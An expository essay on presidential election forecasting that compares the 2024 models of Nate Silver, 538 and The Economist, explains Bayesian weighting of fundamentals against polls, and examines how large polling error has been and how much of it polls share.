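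Her pre-convention lead of 2.3 points would have given 65%. The same polls can therefore look good, slightly bad or very bad for her, depending on which conventions are used for comparison.

In Silver's full model, Harris's chance of winning the Electoral College fell from roughly 55% to 45% in two weeks. In *There’s no “normal” in this election*, Silver (2024) attributed the drop to her weak convention bounce, poor polls for her in Pennsylvania, and the withdrawal of the independent candidate Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who endorsed Trump the day after the convention ended. Her odds kept falling, with Trump at 58.2% on September 5 (The Washington Times, 2024) and 63.8% a few days later.

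### The dispute over Harris's bounce

Critics objected that Silver was correcting for a convention bounce that had never happened. Harris had replaced Joe Biden as the candidate only a month before the convention, and the excitement a convention usually brings had come early. Good Morning America's *Harris got a polling bounce before her convention, not after* (2024), an analysis from Silver's old site, found that her support rose from about 45% to 47% between July 24 and the start of the convention, and by only about half a point afterwards. *The Economist* agreed, calculating that her post-convention gain was smaller than those of 17 of the previous 19 Democratic nominees, according to National Review (2024).

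Silver's main defence was that Kennedy's withdrawal on August 23 could have hidden Harris's bounce by cancelling part of it. The model had her ahead by 4.3 points that day, which suggested that she was on her way to a typical gain. But the analysis from Silver's old site found that removing Kennedy from the polls helped Trump by only 0.2 points, and Silver himself had expected an effect of half a point or less. For this explanation to work, Kennedy's endorsement must have moved more voters than his absence from the ballot did.

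Silver also argued that the correction was not the main reason for Harris's decline. Legal Insurrection's *Liberals’ Knives Come Out for Nate Silver* (2024) reproduces his September 6 posts, in which he wrote that her uncorrected averages had fallen in most swing states since the Democratic convention began. In PJ Media's *Nate Silver Warns That Kamala Harris Has One Big Problem* (2024), he explains that the correction had helped Harris after the Republican convention in July, turning a 0.4-point Trump lead into a very slight Harris lead.

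Two readers on Silver Bulletin (2024), Silver's newsletter, also disagreed about whether to change a model during a campaign. One argued that dropping a long-standing rule because its result looked odd would let the forecaster's own opinions into the model. The other replied that the rule made no sense for a candidate with flat polls, and that the model could at most have allowed for a possible hidden bounce. The second reader's proposal is attractive in Bayesian terms. Past bounces vary a lot, so a forecaster could give the bounce a distribution, with some chance that it was near zero, and use later polls to narrow it.

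Those later polls gave Silver some support. Silver reported that Harris's national lead was down to 2.2 points on September 10, the day of her debate with Trump, which is closer to the corrected 1.5 than to the uncorrected 3.5. A fading bounce could explain the decline, but so could Kennedy's endorsement or ordinary noise, and by the following week the debate had lifted her lead to 2.9. Trump's victory in November doesn't show whether the correction was right either, because the correction was a prediction about the polls, which were too favourable to Harris, and it had expired long before the election.

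### Which years to learn volatility from

Estimates of how far opinion can move after the summer depend heavily on which elections are included. Gelman points out that Jimmy Carter was once about 30 points ahead in 1976 and barely won. In 1988 Michael Dukakis led by as much as 17 points, then lost by 8. Recent campaigns have been much steadier. The 2024 campaign included a disastrous debate for Biden, an attempt on Trump's life, a change of Democratic candidate and two conventions. After these events, Trump's average support was up 0.3 points from the start and the Democrats' was up 3.1.

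This became an open dispute in July 2024, after Silver had left FiveThirtyEight with his model and G. Elliott Morris had built a new one for the site, by then called 538. In *Why I don't buy 538's new election model*, Silver objected that Morris had used elections since 1948 to estimate how much polls move, although polls now swing much less. He separated drift, the movement of polls before election day, from error, the gap between the final polls and the result. Error could still be large, as in 2020, but he thought polarisation had reduced drift. Gelman (2024), in *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*, called this the crux of the disagreement.

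Silver's article gives enough numbers to estimate how much the choice mattered. His model had Biden losing the popular vote by 0.6 points, with a 1.4% chance of winning it by 10 or more. 538 had Biden winning by 2.6 points, with a 14% chance of winning by 10 or more. If the forecasts are normally distributed, these figures imply standard deviations of about 4.8 and 6.9 points in the lead, or 2.4 and 3.4 points in vote share. Assuming Biden needed to win the popular vote by 2 points to carry the Electoral College, one can then estimate his chances using each model's expected margin with the other's standard deviation.

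| Expected popular-vote margin | With Silver's narrower spread | With 538's wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Biden behind by 0.6, as in Silver's model | 29% | 35% |
| Biden ahead by 2.6, as in 538's model | 55% | 53% |

The top-left and bottom-right figures come close to the published chances of 28% and 53%, so the sketch is a reasonable guide. Changing the expected margin moves Biden's chance by 18 to 26 points, compared with 2 to 6 points for changing only the spread.

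The choice of years also affects the expected margin. If those years suggest that opinion can still swing a long way, July polls are weak evidence about November, and a model gives more weight to its fundamentals. The fundamentals favoured Biden, while the polls favoured Trump. This explains only part of 538's result, because the site later concluded that its model had given the fundamentals more weight than intended.

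The spread has a larger effect when one candidate is well ahead. With a 10-point lead in the forecast, the trailing candidate has a 2% chance of winning the popular vote under Silver's spread and a 7% chance under 538's. Silver published a larger difference in 2016, when he gave Clinton a 65% chance with a model that used elections since 1972. Paste's *Nate Silver’s Rationale on Trump is Inherently Misguided* quotes his estimate that calibrating the model only on elections since 2000, when the polls had been largely accurate, would raise her chance to 95%. He kept the longer period because he doubted that the polls would stay that accurate. Trump won, so the 65% forecast had a Brier score of 0.42, and a 95% forecast would have had a score of 0.90.

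Silver's own 2020 forecast makes his 2024 criticism harder to defend, though the two are not inconsistent. Gelman noticed that FiveThirtyEight's 95% interval for Florida was 32 points wide in August 2020, when Silver ran the forecast. The Pennsylvania interval that Silver called almost certainly too wide in 2024 was 35 points, and it came a month earlier in the campaign. Gelman accepted that the 2020 pandemic election could justify more caution than a rematch between two familiar candidates. He also wondered whether working for FiveThirtyEight made forecasters more cautious, since Morris had published narrower intervals at *The Economist*.

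There are good reasons to believe that voters are now more fixed in their choices, and a forecaster who ignores this will overestimate trailing candidates' chances. But the steady record since 2000 covers only six elections through 2020. If each had a 10% chance of a huge swing, the chance of seeing none would still be 53%. Forecasters can therefore use recent elections to estimate the typical amount of movement, but those elections are a poor guide to rare extremes.

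Forecasters can adjust for differences between elections instead of dropping every election before a cut-off year. Silver's model keeps the older elections and adjusts the expected drift using an index of nine factors, including polarisation, the number of undecided voters, how much the polls have moved so far and whether the candidates have run before. A polarised race between candidates who have run before therefore gets a narrower spread than the 1976 campaign did. The modeller still has to decide which factors matter and estimate their effects from the same small number of elections.

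### When the candidate changes

When Biden withdrew and endorsed Harris on July 21, 2024, forecasters had to decide which past elections resembled the new race. The nearest precedent was 1968, when Lyndon Johnson dropped out and Humphrey, his vice president, lost to Nixon. ABC News' *How elections forecasters became political 'prophets'* recounts that Louis Bean, an economist famous for his forecasts, had tentatively predicted a year ahead that Johnson would beat Nixon, but Johnson's withdrawal undid that prediction. The precedent was imperfect, because Johnson withdrew during an unpopular war and in March, well before his party's convention, whereas Biden withdrew less than a month before his.

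Forecasters whose models use the fundamentals had to decide whether to count Harris as an incumbent, since she belonged to the party in power but was not the president. A few days before Biden withdrew, a reader asked Gelman what forecasters should do in such a case. He recommended treating the Democrats as the incumbent party without an incumbent candidate, correcting any home-state effects, and keeping the old polls but giving them less weight and adding an allowance for the unknown effect of a new candidate. He also suspected that incumbency was a handicap for Biden, given his low approval ratings. If so, removing the usual incumbency bonus would move the forecast in the wrong direction.

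Silver removed the bonus for Harris. His fundamentals had favoured Biden by about 2 points in the popular vote, but they showed almost an exact tie with Harris as the candidate. They had a 25% weight at the end of July, so the change lowered her forecast margin by about half a point. Given the spread estimated above for his model, that lowered her chance of winning by around 4 percentage points. The polls mattered more, as Silver reports in *How the election model handles a candidate swap* that Biden's last forecast gave him a 27% chance, while Harris began at 38% and rose to 43% a day later after strong swing-state polls.

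Silver dropped the Biden polls, which Gelman had suggested keeping, and used only polls of Harris against Trump that began on or after June 28, the day after the Biden–Trump debate. Pollsters had asked about Harris only occasionally before then. Several parts of his uncertainty index rose because there were fewer polls, the polls had moved more, and only one candidate had run in the previous election. The closest precedent in the model's data for a candidate swap was Ross Perot, an independent who left the 1992 race and later rejoined it.

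Other models needed less adjustment because their inputs did not depend on who the candidate was. Abramowitz's Time for Change equation, for example, applied the single-term bonus to Harris unchanged. *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* (Mongrain and Stegmaier, 2024) describes a state-level model by Jay DeSart that counts a party's consecutive terms and produces forecasts a year ahead, before anyone knows the nominees. It predicted that Harris would win 50.7% of the two-party vote but lose the Electoral College. Lichtman's Keys, by contrast, are statements that must be judged true or false, and the statement that the incumbent party's candidate is the sitting president became false when Harris replaced Biden.

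Biden withdrew four days after the submission deadline for the academic forecasts in *PS: Political Science & Politics*. The editors let authors revise their models, but one team could not simply recode a variable, because it had asked ordinary citizens who they thought would win and they had answered about Biden. Its forecast of 45.0% remained a forecast for him.

Even in September, Silver thought there were several defensible views of the race's normal state. His fundamentals implied a tied popular vote. Democrats had led the popular vote by an average of 3.3 points over the previous two elections and 2.3 points over all those since 2000. Before the June debate, Biden had been about a 2-to-1 underdog, and Harris had polled no better than he had. Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points, which was closer to a tie than to either average.

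## How polls are combined with a prior, and how far the prior moves the result

After choosing a prior, whether from a regression equation or a few similar elections, a forecaster has to combine it with this year's polls. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying two curves. The first gives the prior probability of each possible vote share, and the second gives how likely the observed polls would be if that share were the final result. Most of the probability then lies on vote shares that fit both the prior and the polls.

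### The updating formula

Suppose both curves are normal. The prior for the vote share *v* has centre *m* and standard deviation *s*. The polls average *y*, and *t* is the standard deviation of the gap between that average and the election result. Multiplying the curves adds their exponents, so the posterior is proportional to

exp(−½(*v* − *m*)²/*s*² − ½(*v* − *y*)²/*t*²)

The exponent is quadratic in *v*, which makes the posterior a normal curve too. Its peak is where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

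posterior centre = (*m*/*s*² + *y*/*t*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

The curvature at the peak gives the width:

posterior standard deviation = 1 / √(1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

Statisticians call 1/*s*² and 1/*t*² precisions. The posterior centre is an average of the prior's centre and the polls, each weighted by its precision. The posterior's precision is the sum of those two precisions.

The table shows how the combined estimate changes as the prior gets wider. The prior is centred on 52%, and the polls are at 49% with a standard deviation of 2 points.

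| Prior's standard deviation | Weight on the prior | Posterior centre | Posterior standard deviation | Chance of winning the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 64% | 50.9% | 1.2 points | 78% |
| 3 points | 31% | 49.9% | 1.7 points | 48% |
| 6 points | 10% | 49.3% | 1.9 points | 36% |
| No prior | 0% | 49.0% | 2.0 points | 31% |

The polls are the same in every row, but the candidate goes from clear favourite to clear underdog. Forecasters disagree about the width of the prior by enough to change which candidate is favoured. Abramowitz once published a standard error of 2 points for his equation, while Lauderdale and Linzer's interval implies about 3.6. In this example, the candidate has a 64% chance of winning with a standard error of 2 points and a 43% chance with 3.6.

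Moving the prior's centre changes the forecast in proportion to the prior's weight. At a weight of 31%, a one-point move changes the forecast by only 0.31 points. In a close race, though, even a small change in the predicted vote can change the win probability substantially. *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing* (2024), written three days before the 2024 election, calculates that raising Harris's predicted vote from 51.6% to 52% would have raised her chance of winning from even to about 60%. The two 2024 equations compared earlier differed by 1.6 points. At a weight of 31%, that difference would move the forecast by half a point and the win probability by about 12 percentage points.

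In this formula, the posterior's width depends only on *s* and *t*, so the forecast is equally confident whether the prior and the polls agree or are ten points apart. A forecaster might reasonably be less sure when they are far apart, because at least one of them must be badly wrong. Curves with fatter tails than the normal curve allow for this, because they give large misses a higher probability.

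### A model of the whole campaign

In a real campaign, polls arrive over many months, from dozens of firms, and unevenly across the states. Drew Linzer built a model for 2012 that handles all of this in one calculation. It drew on earlier work that ABC News lists in its account of 538's method, including Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien's treatment of support as a smooth curve over the campaign and Simon Jackman's Bayesian model of Australian polls. *The Economist*'s 2024 model follows Linzer's framework, and Han and colleagues set out its equations. In simplified form, there are three:

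support on Election Day = fundamentals forecast + prior error

support on day *t* = support on day *t* + 1, plus a random step

support in a poll = support that day + polling error in the state + pollster effects + leftover error

The first line is the prior for every state at once, so the modeller has to specify how uncertain the forecast is in each state and how strongly a surprise in one state implies a surprise in another.

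The second line is a random walk that runs backward from Election Day. Running it backward ties the end of the campaign to the fundamentals, whereas a walk that ran forward from today's polls would keep the forecast centred on those polls, with uncertainty that grew over time. In a state with no polls and no information from elsewhere, the estimated line is flat at the fundamentals forecast. With polls, the line passes close to them, then bends from the latest ones toward the fundamentals as Election Day approaches.

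The third line connects the walk to the data. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of one party's support divided by the other's, which keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. Near an even split, a point of vote share equals about 0.04 on this scale. A national poll measures a weighted average of support in all the states, so it provides some information about each of them.

Pollster effects, also called house effects, are the tendencies of particular firms to show better results for one side. If one firm regularly shows the Democrat 2 points higher than other firms do in the same state at the same time, the model attributes much of that gap to the firm and adjusts its polls. The model has similar terms for interview method, for whether a poll covers all registered voters or only likely ones, and for partisan pollsters. These corrections don't remove errors that polls share.

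### Why the prior fades

The gap between today's polls and the result comes from sampling error, movement in opinion before the election, and error that the polls share. If these are independent, their variances add up to *t*². More polls reduce the sampling error. The expected movement in opinion shrinks as the election approaches, because a random walk with *d* days left has a standard deviation of √*d* times its daily step. Neither more polls nor the passing of time reduces the shared error.

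Six weeks before the 2012 election, a simulation on Linzer's website, Votamatic, allowed opinion in a state to swing by up to 4 points either way with 95% probability, an assumption Linzer called generous. That range implies a daily step of about 0.3 points. The next table uses that step, a shared error of 1.5 points, and the same prior, centred on 52% with a standard deviation of 3 points. It ignores sampling error and holds the polls at 49%.

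| Days left | Weight on the prior | Forecast vote share | Chance of winning the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 50.7% | 62% |
| 25 | 33% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 0 | 20% | 49.6% | 38% |

The candidate's chance of winning falls by 24 percentage points without any change in the polls. Even on Election Day, the prior still has a fifth of the weight because of the shared error.

The fundamentals lose weight as the election approaches, but this does not make the forecast's direction predictable. In July 2024 Slate argued that 538's forecast would become less favourable to Biden for this reason. *Polling averages and political forecasts* replies that this is true only if the polls stay where they are. In the example above, the forecast made with 100 days left already includes an expected gain of about 1.3 points for the candidate before Election Day, and it assumes that the polls understate the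 candidate by another 0.3. The forecast stays roughly level if the polls rise as expected, but should fall if they remain at 49%, because the expected gain has not happened.

A sound forecast is a martingale, meaning that its expected value tomorrow equals its value today. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* uses this property to check how much daily movement in opinion the model allows. If the model allows too little, its early probabilities are too extreme, and a large swing in opinion could move a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to below 10%, which should almost never happen if the probabilities are sound.

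### Linzer's test of his own prior

Linzer thought the prior was one of the main ways his 2012 forecast could go wrong, so he reran the model with different priors. His original prior gave Barack Obama 52.7% of the national two-party vote, one percentage point less than in 2008. Votamatic's *Sensitivity to Prior Assumptions* (2012) gives the results for that prior and for two less favourable to Obama.

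| Centre of the prior | Obama's chance of winning | Median electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| 52.7% | 97% | 328 |
| 51.7% | 89% | 314 |
| 50.7% | 81% | 303 |

A 2-point range is realistic, because Abramowitz's change to his own equation that year lowered its forecast for Obama by about as much. Obama remains the favourite in every row. Linzer attributed this to Obama's strong state polls, which put him well ahead in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Wisconsin and ahead by less in Virginia, Michigan and Colorado. But Mitt Romney's chance of winning rises from 3% to 19%, a big difference to someone deciding how to prepare for a Romney presidency.

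Silver gave Romney a 35% chance at the same time. Linzer attributed the difference to a long tail in Silver's simulations, in which Obama sometimes won fewer than 150 electoral votes. The comparison is loose because the two models also differed in other ways, but the gap between them was twice as large as the effect of lowering Linzer's prior by 2 points. A reader defended the longer tail, arguing that even a once-in-50-years political shock would put about 4% of the probability at each end of the distribution. That would justify more caution than Linzer's 97% for Obama, but much less than Silver's 35% for Romney.

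All of these forecasts had Obama ahead, so his win, with 332 electoral votes, doesn't settle which was best.

### Which states respond to the prior

Linzer changed only the centre of the prior and reported national results. Han and colleagues looked at individual states and changed more of the assumptions. In the first version of their study, from October 2025, they ran *The Economist*'s model as if it were 90 days before the 2016 election. (A 2026 version adds tests of polling error and state correlation.)

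Refitting such a large model for every change is slow, so they reused the simulations from a single fit. They moved from the old assumption to the new one in 30 small steps, at each step giving more weight to the simulations that fitted the new assumption better. When too few simulations had most of the weight, they generated new ones. The estimates were almost identical to those from complete refits.

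Han and colleagues first raised and lowered the fundamentals forecast for California alone. California's own forecast moved visibly, even though the state had plenty of polls. Ohio's forecast barely changed, as expected for a state with frequent polls. Arkansas's also moved little, which was more surprising, because the state had only one poll at that point and should have been open to influence from other states. They suggest that the model's prior had only a weak correlation between Arkansas and California. So a state with few polls is sensitive to its own prior, but it responds to another state's prior only if the model correlates the two states.

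Next, they changed the width of the prior in every state, multiplying or dividing it by up to 1.25. The polls favoured Hillary Clinton more than the fundamentals did, so a wider prior generally raised her forecast and a narrower one lowered it. The effect was clear in Arkansas and clearest in Utah, where a narrower prior pulled the forecast toward the fundamentals. In California and Ohio, the changes were smaller and came mostly after the test date, because polls had already fixed the estimates for earlier days.

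This range is narrow compared with the fourfold difference in the first table, but it can still matter. In that example, scaling a 3-point prior up or down by a factor of 1.25 moves the candidate's chance between 56% and 42%.

Changing the size of the random walk's steps had mixed effects. One likely reason is that larger steps increase the prior's influence by making today's polls a weaker guide to November, but also let the estimated line follow the most recent polls more closely. Han and colleagues conclude that forecasters worried about polling bias should adjust the prior's width instead of the step size. That advice is based on one model on one day of one campaign, and the balance between these effects could differ closer to an election.

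Finally, they inserted an imaginary Pennsylvania poll showing an even split, dated ten days after the test date. They gave it the characteristics of an NBC telephone poll of registered voters and increased its size from 20 respondents to 600. The poll already had a noticeable effect at 200 respondents, even though Pennsylvania had many polls, most of them larger. A poll of 200 has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, so the forecast responded strongly to weak evidence. The poll's date probably contributed, since no other Pennsylvania poll from those ten days could offset it.

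Han and colleagues measured all of these effects in vote share. Near an even race, the 0.4-point rule roughly converts them to win probability. But a forecast made 90 days out is less certain than one made in the final week, so the same shift in vote share would move the odds less.

### The same polls in July 2024

Forecasters rarely publish tests like these during a campaign, but comparing two forecasts from July 2024 comes close to one. Silver and 538 had similar polls of Biden against Trump and similar fundamentals, but they published very different odds.

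538's first forecast, on June 11, showed a tied race, according to ABC News' *Trump, Biden tied in 538's new election forecast* (2024). MNI's *Nate Silver's election forecast bullish on Trump* (2024) reports that Silver launched his on June 26 and gave Trump a 66% chance of winning. The next day Biden debated Trump and did badly. Trump's lead in 538's national average then grew by about 2 points, but Biden's chance of winning in its forecast fell only slightly, to a low of 46% on July 5. MNI (2024) reported on July 2 that Silver and *The Economist* both gave Trump about a 73% chance.

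| Date | Biden's chance, 538 | Biden's chance, Silver | Biden's chance, *The Economist* |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26–27 | 50% | about 34% | |
| July 2–4 | 48% | about 27% | about 27% |
| July 18 | 53% | 28% | 25% |
| July 20–21 | 48% | 27% | |

By July 18, Biden's chance of winning in 538's model was higher than before the debate. New economic data had improved his fundamentals, and the model gave them enough weight to more than offset his decline in the polls. Two days later Trump was back in front, 51 to 48, according to MishTalk's blog post *Nate Silver Blasts the 538 Election Forecast, His Previous Site*. Biden withdrew the following day.

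*Would Kamala Harris be a stronger candidate than Biden?* (Morris, 2024) had already shown how much the fundamentals mattered to 538's forecast. Adding them to the polls raised Biden's chance of winning from 35% to 48% but lowered Harris's from 38% to 31%. The full model gave a bonus to a sitting president, which Harris would not have received.

### How much weight the fundamentals had

Silver's and 538's priors favored Biden by similar margins. *2024 presidential election model methodology update* (Silver, 2024) describes a prior that combined an economic index with the record of incumbents since 1880 and gave Biden an advantage of 2 to 3 points. 538's prior used 11 economic indicators, presidential approval and incumbency, and had him ahead by 3.3 points.

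The weights were much further apart. Silver used about 70% polls and 30% fundamentals. 538 did not publish a weight, but it can be calculated from its national figures on July 18. 538 expected Trump to lead the final polls by 1.9 points, had Biden ahead by 3.3 on fundamentals, and forecast a Biden lead of 2.6. The forecast was 4.5 points away from the polling figure, out of the 5.2 points between the polls and the fundamentals, which is a weight of about 85% on the fundamentals.

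Swapping the inputs and the weights shows which of them caused the disagreement. The table gives Biden's forecast lead in the popular vote, with his chance of winning the Electoral College in brackets. It uses Silver's spread from the previous section and again assumes that Biden needed to win the popular vote by 2 points.

| Polls and fundamentals used | 30% weight on fundamentals | 85% weight on fundamentals |
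|---|---|---|
| Silver's (−2.0 and +2.5) | −0.6 (29%) | +1.8 (49%) |
| 538's (−1.9 and +3.3) | −0.3 (31%) | +2.5 (54%) |

Changing the weight on the prior raises Biden's chance by at least 20 percentage points, compared with only a few from changing the inputs, so the dispute was almost entirely about how much to trust the prior.

Silver's main criticism was that 538 gave the fundamentals too much weight. Under the updating formula, the more certain source should get more weight, but 538's own chart showed a wider interval for the fundamentals than for the polls, from roughly a 20-point Trump win to a 30-point Biden win. He also objected to 538's use of polls since 1948 and pointed out that it had measured movement in state polling averages. Many states have few polls, so sampling error alone makes their averages jump around, and some of the movement 538 measured was noise. More generally,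 he warned against strong priors where data are so scarce.

*My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* explains that the weight in a model of this kind follows from the uncertainty assigned to the prior, to movement in opinion and to polling error, rather than being set directly. Someone who objects to the weight must therefore object to one of those uncertainties, or suspect a fault in the calculation.

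Silver had reason to suspect a fault in 538's model because of its Wisconsin forecast. 538 expected Trump to lead the final polls there by 2.7 points and had Biden ahead by 0.2 on fundamentals, but it forecast a Biden lead of 1.3. A weighted average of the two estimates would have fallen between them. A commenter on Gelman's blog worked out how this could have happened, using slightly different figures from the same week. On fundamentals, Biden led by 3.3 nationally and did 3.2 points worse in Wisconsin. In the polls, he trailed by 1.5 nationally and did 0.9 points worse in Wisconsin. The model's national estimate, a Biden lead of 2.1, came mostly from the fundamentals. Its estimate of how much worse he would do in Wisconsin, 1.2 points, came mostly from the polls. Combining the two gave Biden a lead of 0.9 in Wisconsin, a better result for him than either source implied for the state.

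The Wisconsin result was not necessarily a coding error, but it relied on the odd assumption that the polls were a poor guide to the national vote and yet a good guide to the differences between states.

### 538's defence

Morris answered that a 2-point swing in July need not become a 2-point swing in November. Outside the Beltway's *Polls Continue Trumpward Shift* quotes his article from the week of July 8, in which he reran the model with different settings. Assuming less movement in opinion raised Trump's chance, and removing the fundamentals raised it further. He kept the assumption of more movement because assuming less had done worse in tests on past elections. He added that with so few elections to test on, it was "impossible to say that one of us is right or the other is wrong."

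*The only place Biden is winning* (Tani, 2024) quotes an unnamed source at ABC News who gave similar reasons. The source said that polls typically moved by 7 or 8 points between July and Election Day, and that 538 allowed for more polling bias than its rivals and gave more credit to incumbency. Morris described the forecast as "hedging our bets", according to DDHQ's *Biden's odds best since May in new 538 model*.

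538 published enough figures to check whether these assumptions justified the weight. In its June account of the method, it expected the fundamentals to miss the margin in an average state by about 6.5 points, and the final polls in a competitive state to miss by about 3.8. If the 7.5 points of movement are independent of the polling error, the two combine to √(7.5² + 3.8²), or 8.4 points. The updating formula then puts 8.4² / (8.4² + 6.5²), or about 63%, of the weight on the fundamentals.

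That partly supports Morris, because a forecaster who expected so much movement should have relied mainly on the fundamentals in July. But 63% is well below 85%. The interval on 538's chart was also much wider than an average miss of 6.5 points would suggest, and a wider interval calls for a lower weight. Silver was right that the forecast was inconsistent with the assumptions.

### What 538 changed

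538 agreed in late August, after it had rebuilt the model for Harris. ABC News' *How 538 is adjusting our election model for Harris versus Trump* (2024) says that the old version overemphasised the fundamentals, citing its last Pennsylvania forecast as an example. On July 21, Trump led the state's polls by 3.9 points, while the fundamentals favoured Biden by 1. Given the uncertainty in each, the polls should have had 74% of the weight and the fundamentals 26%, for a Trump lead of 2.6. The model instead produced a Trump lead of 0.3, which corresponds to a weight of about 73% on the fundamentals. With the standard deviations that 538 reported, Biden's chance of carrying Pennsylvania was 49% instead of 37%.

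The cause was how the model handled all the states together. It simulated future movement in the polls for three parties in 56 places, using a 168-by-168 matrix to describe how those movements were related. It also imported a matching matrix from the fundamentals model. The model had little other information about future movement, so the simulations ended up close to the fundamentals. 538 maintained that the model was technically working as designed, but its builders had not intended this effect.

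If the intended Pennsylvania weights had been applied to 538's national figures on July 18, Biden would have trailed by about 0.5 points, almost exactly Silver's forecast. With 538's wider spread, that deficit gives Biden a 36% chance of winning, compared with the published 53%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the unintended weight, and much less from differences of opinion about movement and incumbency.

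In the new version, 538 ran a polls-only forecast and a fundamentals-only forecast separately and drew simulations from each. The share of simulations drawn from the polls-only forecast rose on a schedule, from 65% with 200 days left to 81% with 69 days left and 98.5% on Election Day. Readers could now see how much the fundamentals counted on any date.

The new version used the evidence less efficiently. Drawing from two forecasts in turn keeps the full range of outcomes from both, whereas Bayesian updating keeps mainly the outcomes where they overlap. In the first example, with a 3-point prior and the same weights, mixing the two curves gives a standard deviation of 2.7 points instead of 1.7. The candidate's chance of winning changes only slightly, from 48% to 44%, because the race is close. In a race with a clear favourite, the wider spread would change the chance more. The new version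 also could no longer use the gap between polls and fundamentals in similar states to interpret the polls in one state.

Tests on past elections had not exposed the problem, and they are badly suited to finding it because every weight gives the same central forecast when the polls and the fundamentals agree. In early June 2024 the two were still close enough for 538's results to look reasonable. By mid-July they were 5 points apart, and who was ahead in the forecast depended on the weight given to each. Biden then withdrew, so neither the 53% nor the 28% forecast for him could be checked against an election result.

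## Assumptions about polling error and about states moving together

A forecast should still be uncertain on Election Day, no matter how many polls it uses, because most pollsters may be wrong in the same direction. Forecasters have to decide how large this shared error could be and how strongly a polling error in one state implies an error in another. These decisions explain most of the gap between the 2016 forecasts that gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning and those that gave her 99%.

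### What averaging removes

Suppose every poll equals a candidate's true support, plus an error that all the polls share, plus an error of its own. When a forecaster averages *n* polls, the separate errors partly cancel but the shared one stays the same size:

standard deviation of the average = √(*b*² + *e*²/*n*)

Here *b* is the standard deviation of the shared error, and *e* is the standard deviation of each poll's own error. In the table, *e* is 2 points and *b* is zero or 1.5 points, a realistic value for state polls of presidential elections.

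| Polls averaged | No shared error | Shared error of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 1.5 points |

When polls share an error, averaging 100 of them is barely more accurate than averaging 10. If a candidate averages 51% in 100 polls, a forecaster who ignores the shared error will treat victory as certain, while one who allows for it will give the candidate a 75% chance.

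Since this year's polls cannot reveal an error that they all share, a forecaster needs outside information to estimate it. In most models that comes from the fundamentals. If they predict a share *m* with standard deviation *s*, and the polls average *y*, the best estimate of the shared error is

expected shared error = (*y* − *m*) × *b*² / (*b*² + *s*²)

With polls at 54%, fundamentals at 50%, *s* at 3 points and *b* at 2, the model estimates that the polls are about 1.2 points too high. Without the fundamentals, its estimate of this error would be zero whatever the polls showed.

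Gelman's *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* describes a test from October 2020 in which *The Economist*'s team added 4 points to Joe Biden's share in every Pennsylvania poll. The model's estimate of his support there rose by about 3 points. Gelman thought this was reasonable because all of the state's polls could have been wrong in the same direction.

Close agreement among polls is weak evidence that they are accurate. In a close race, the results of random samples of 1,000 people should have a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, used a model like *The Economist*'s to simulate the national polls from the last ten days of the 2016 campaign, and found that the real polls varied much less than the simulated ones. One explanation is herding, in which pollsters adjust their results toward the consensus. When he let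 each simulated pollster publish a mixture of its own result and the consensus, the small variation in the real polls became plausible under the model. If pollsters herd, ten polls contain less information than ten independent samples.

### How large the error has been

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level contests between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of a campaign, so opinion had less time to change before the vote.

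For each contest, they estimated the bias shared by all the polls, which could change steadily over the three weeks, and how widely individual polls scattered around it. Total error in the table is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.

| Contest | Total error of a poll | Error expected from sampling alone | Average size of the shared bias | Results inside the polls' 95% intervals |
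|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points | 73% |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 2.3 points | 74% |
| President | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | 88% |

The polls must have shared some of their error, because extra noise in individual polls could not explain these misses. When Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated unbiased polls with twice the usual sampling variance, the simulated averages were still closer to the results than the real ones. If the biases are normally distributed, an average absolute bias of 1.2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the figure used in the first table.

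Pollsters have similar trouble reaching some groups and use similar questions to decide who is likely to vote, so an unexpected surge in turnout affects many polls, often in several races. Within a state, the biases in polls for different offices had correlations of 0.39 to 0.50. Across all 608 contests, however, the errors centred on zero, so the polls had no lasting lean toward either party.

Overall, the typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what the published margins of error implied. That ratio won't hold for every poll, because bias does not shrink as samples grow. A commenter on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, pointed out that a huge online poll can therefore have a large bias despite its tiny margin of error, and Gelman, one of the study's authors, agreed. Another commenter reported that errors in Senate polls became smaller but more uniform between 1990 and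 2022. If so, individual polls have improved, but averaging them removes less of the remaining error.

The estimates also depend on how one separates polling error from late changes of mind. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, objected that the model used by Shirani-Mehr's team allows only steady trends, so it counts any departure from a steady trend as polling error. In Florida in 2016, for instance, opinion shifted late toward Donald Trump and the last polls were fairly accurate. But as Tierney and Volfovsky added older polls, the steady-trend model estimated with increasing certainty that the polls had overstated Clinton's support.

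Their alternative is a random walk that ends at the actual result. For a single poll taken *t* days before the election, the weight of the evidence about bias is

1 / (τ² + *t*γ²)

where τ is the poll's own scatter and γ is the size of opinion's daily steps. Older polls count for less, especially when opinion is volatile. This method gave biases about 10% smaller in presidential contests and 25% smaller in Senate contests. It still found that polls had overstated Democrats by about 2 points in both 2016 and 2020.

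Undecided voters make this distinction even harder to draw. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of the unusually large polling bias in 2016 to them. As many as 12% of voters were undecided or backing minor candidates late in that campaign. If the other 88% split evenly and the 12% broke two to one for one candidate, the result would be 52% to 48%. A forecaster who had set those voters aside would predict a tie and miss each candidate's share by 2 points, even with perfect measurements of everyone else.

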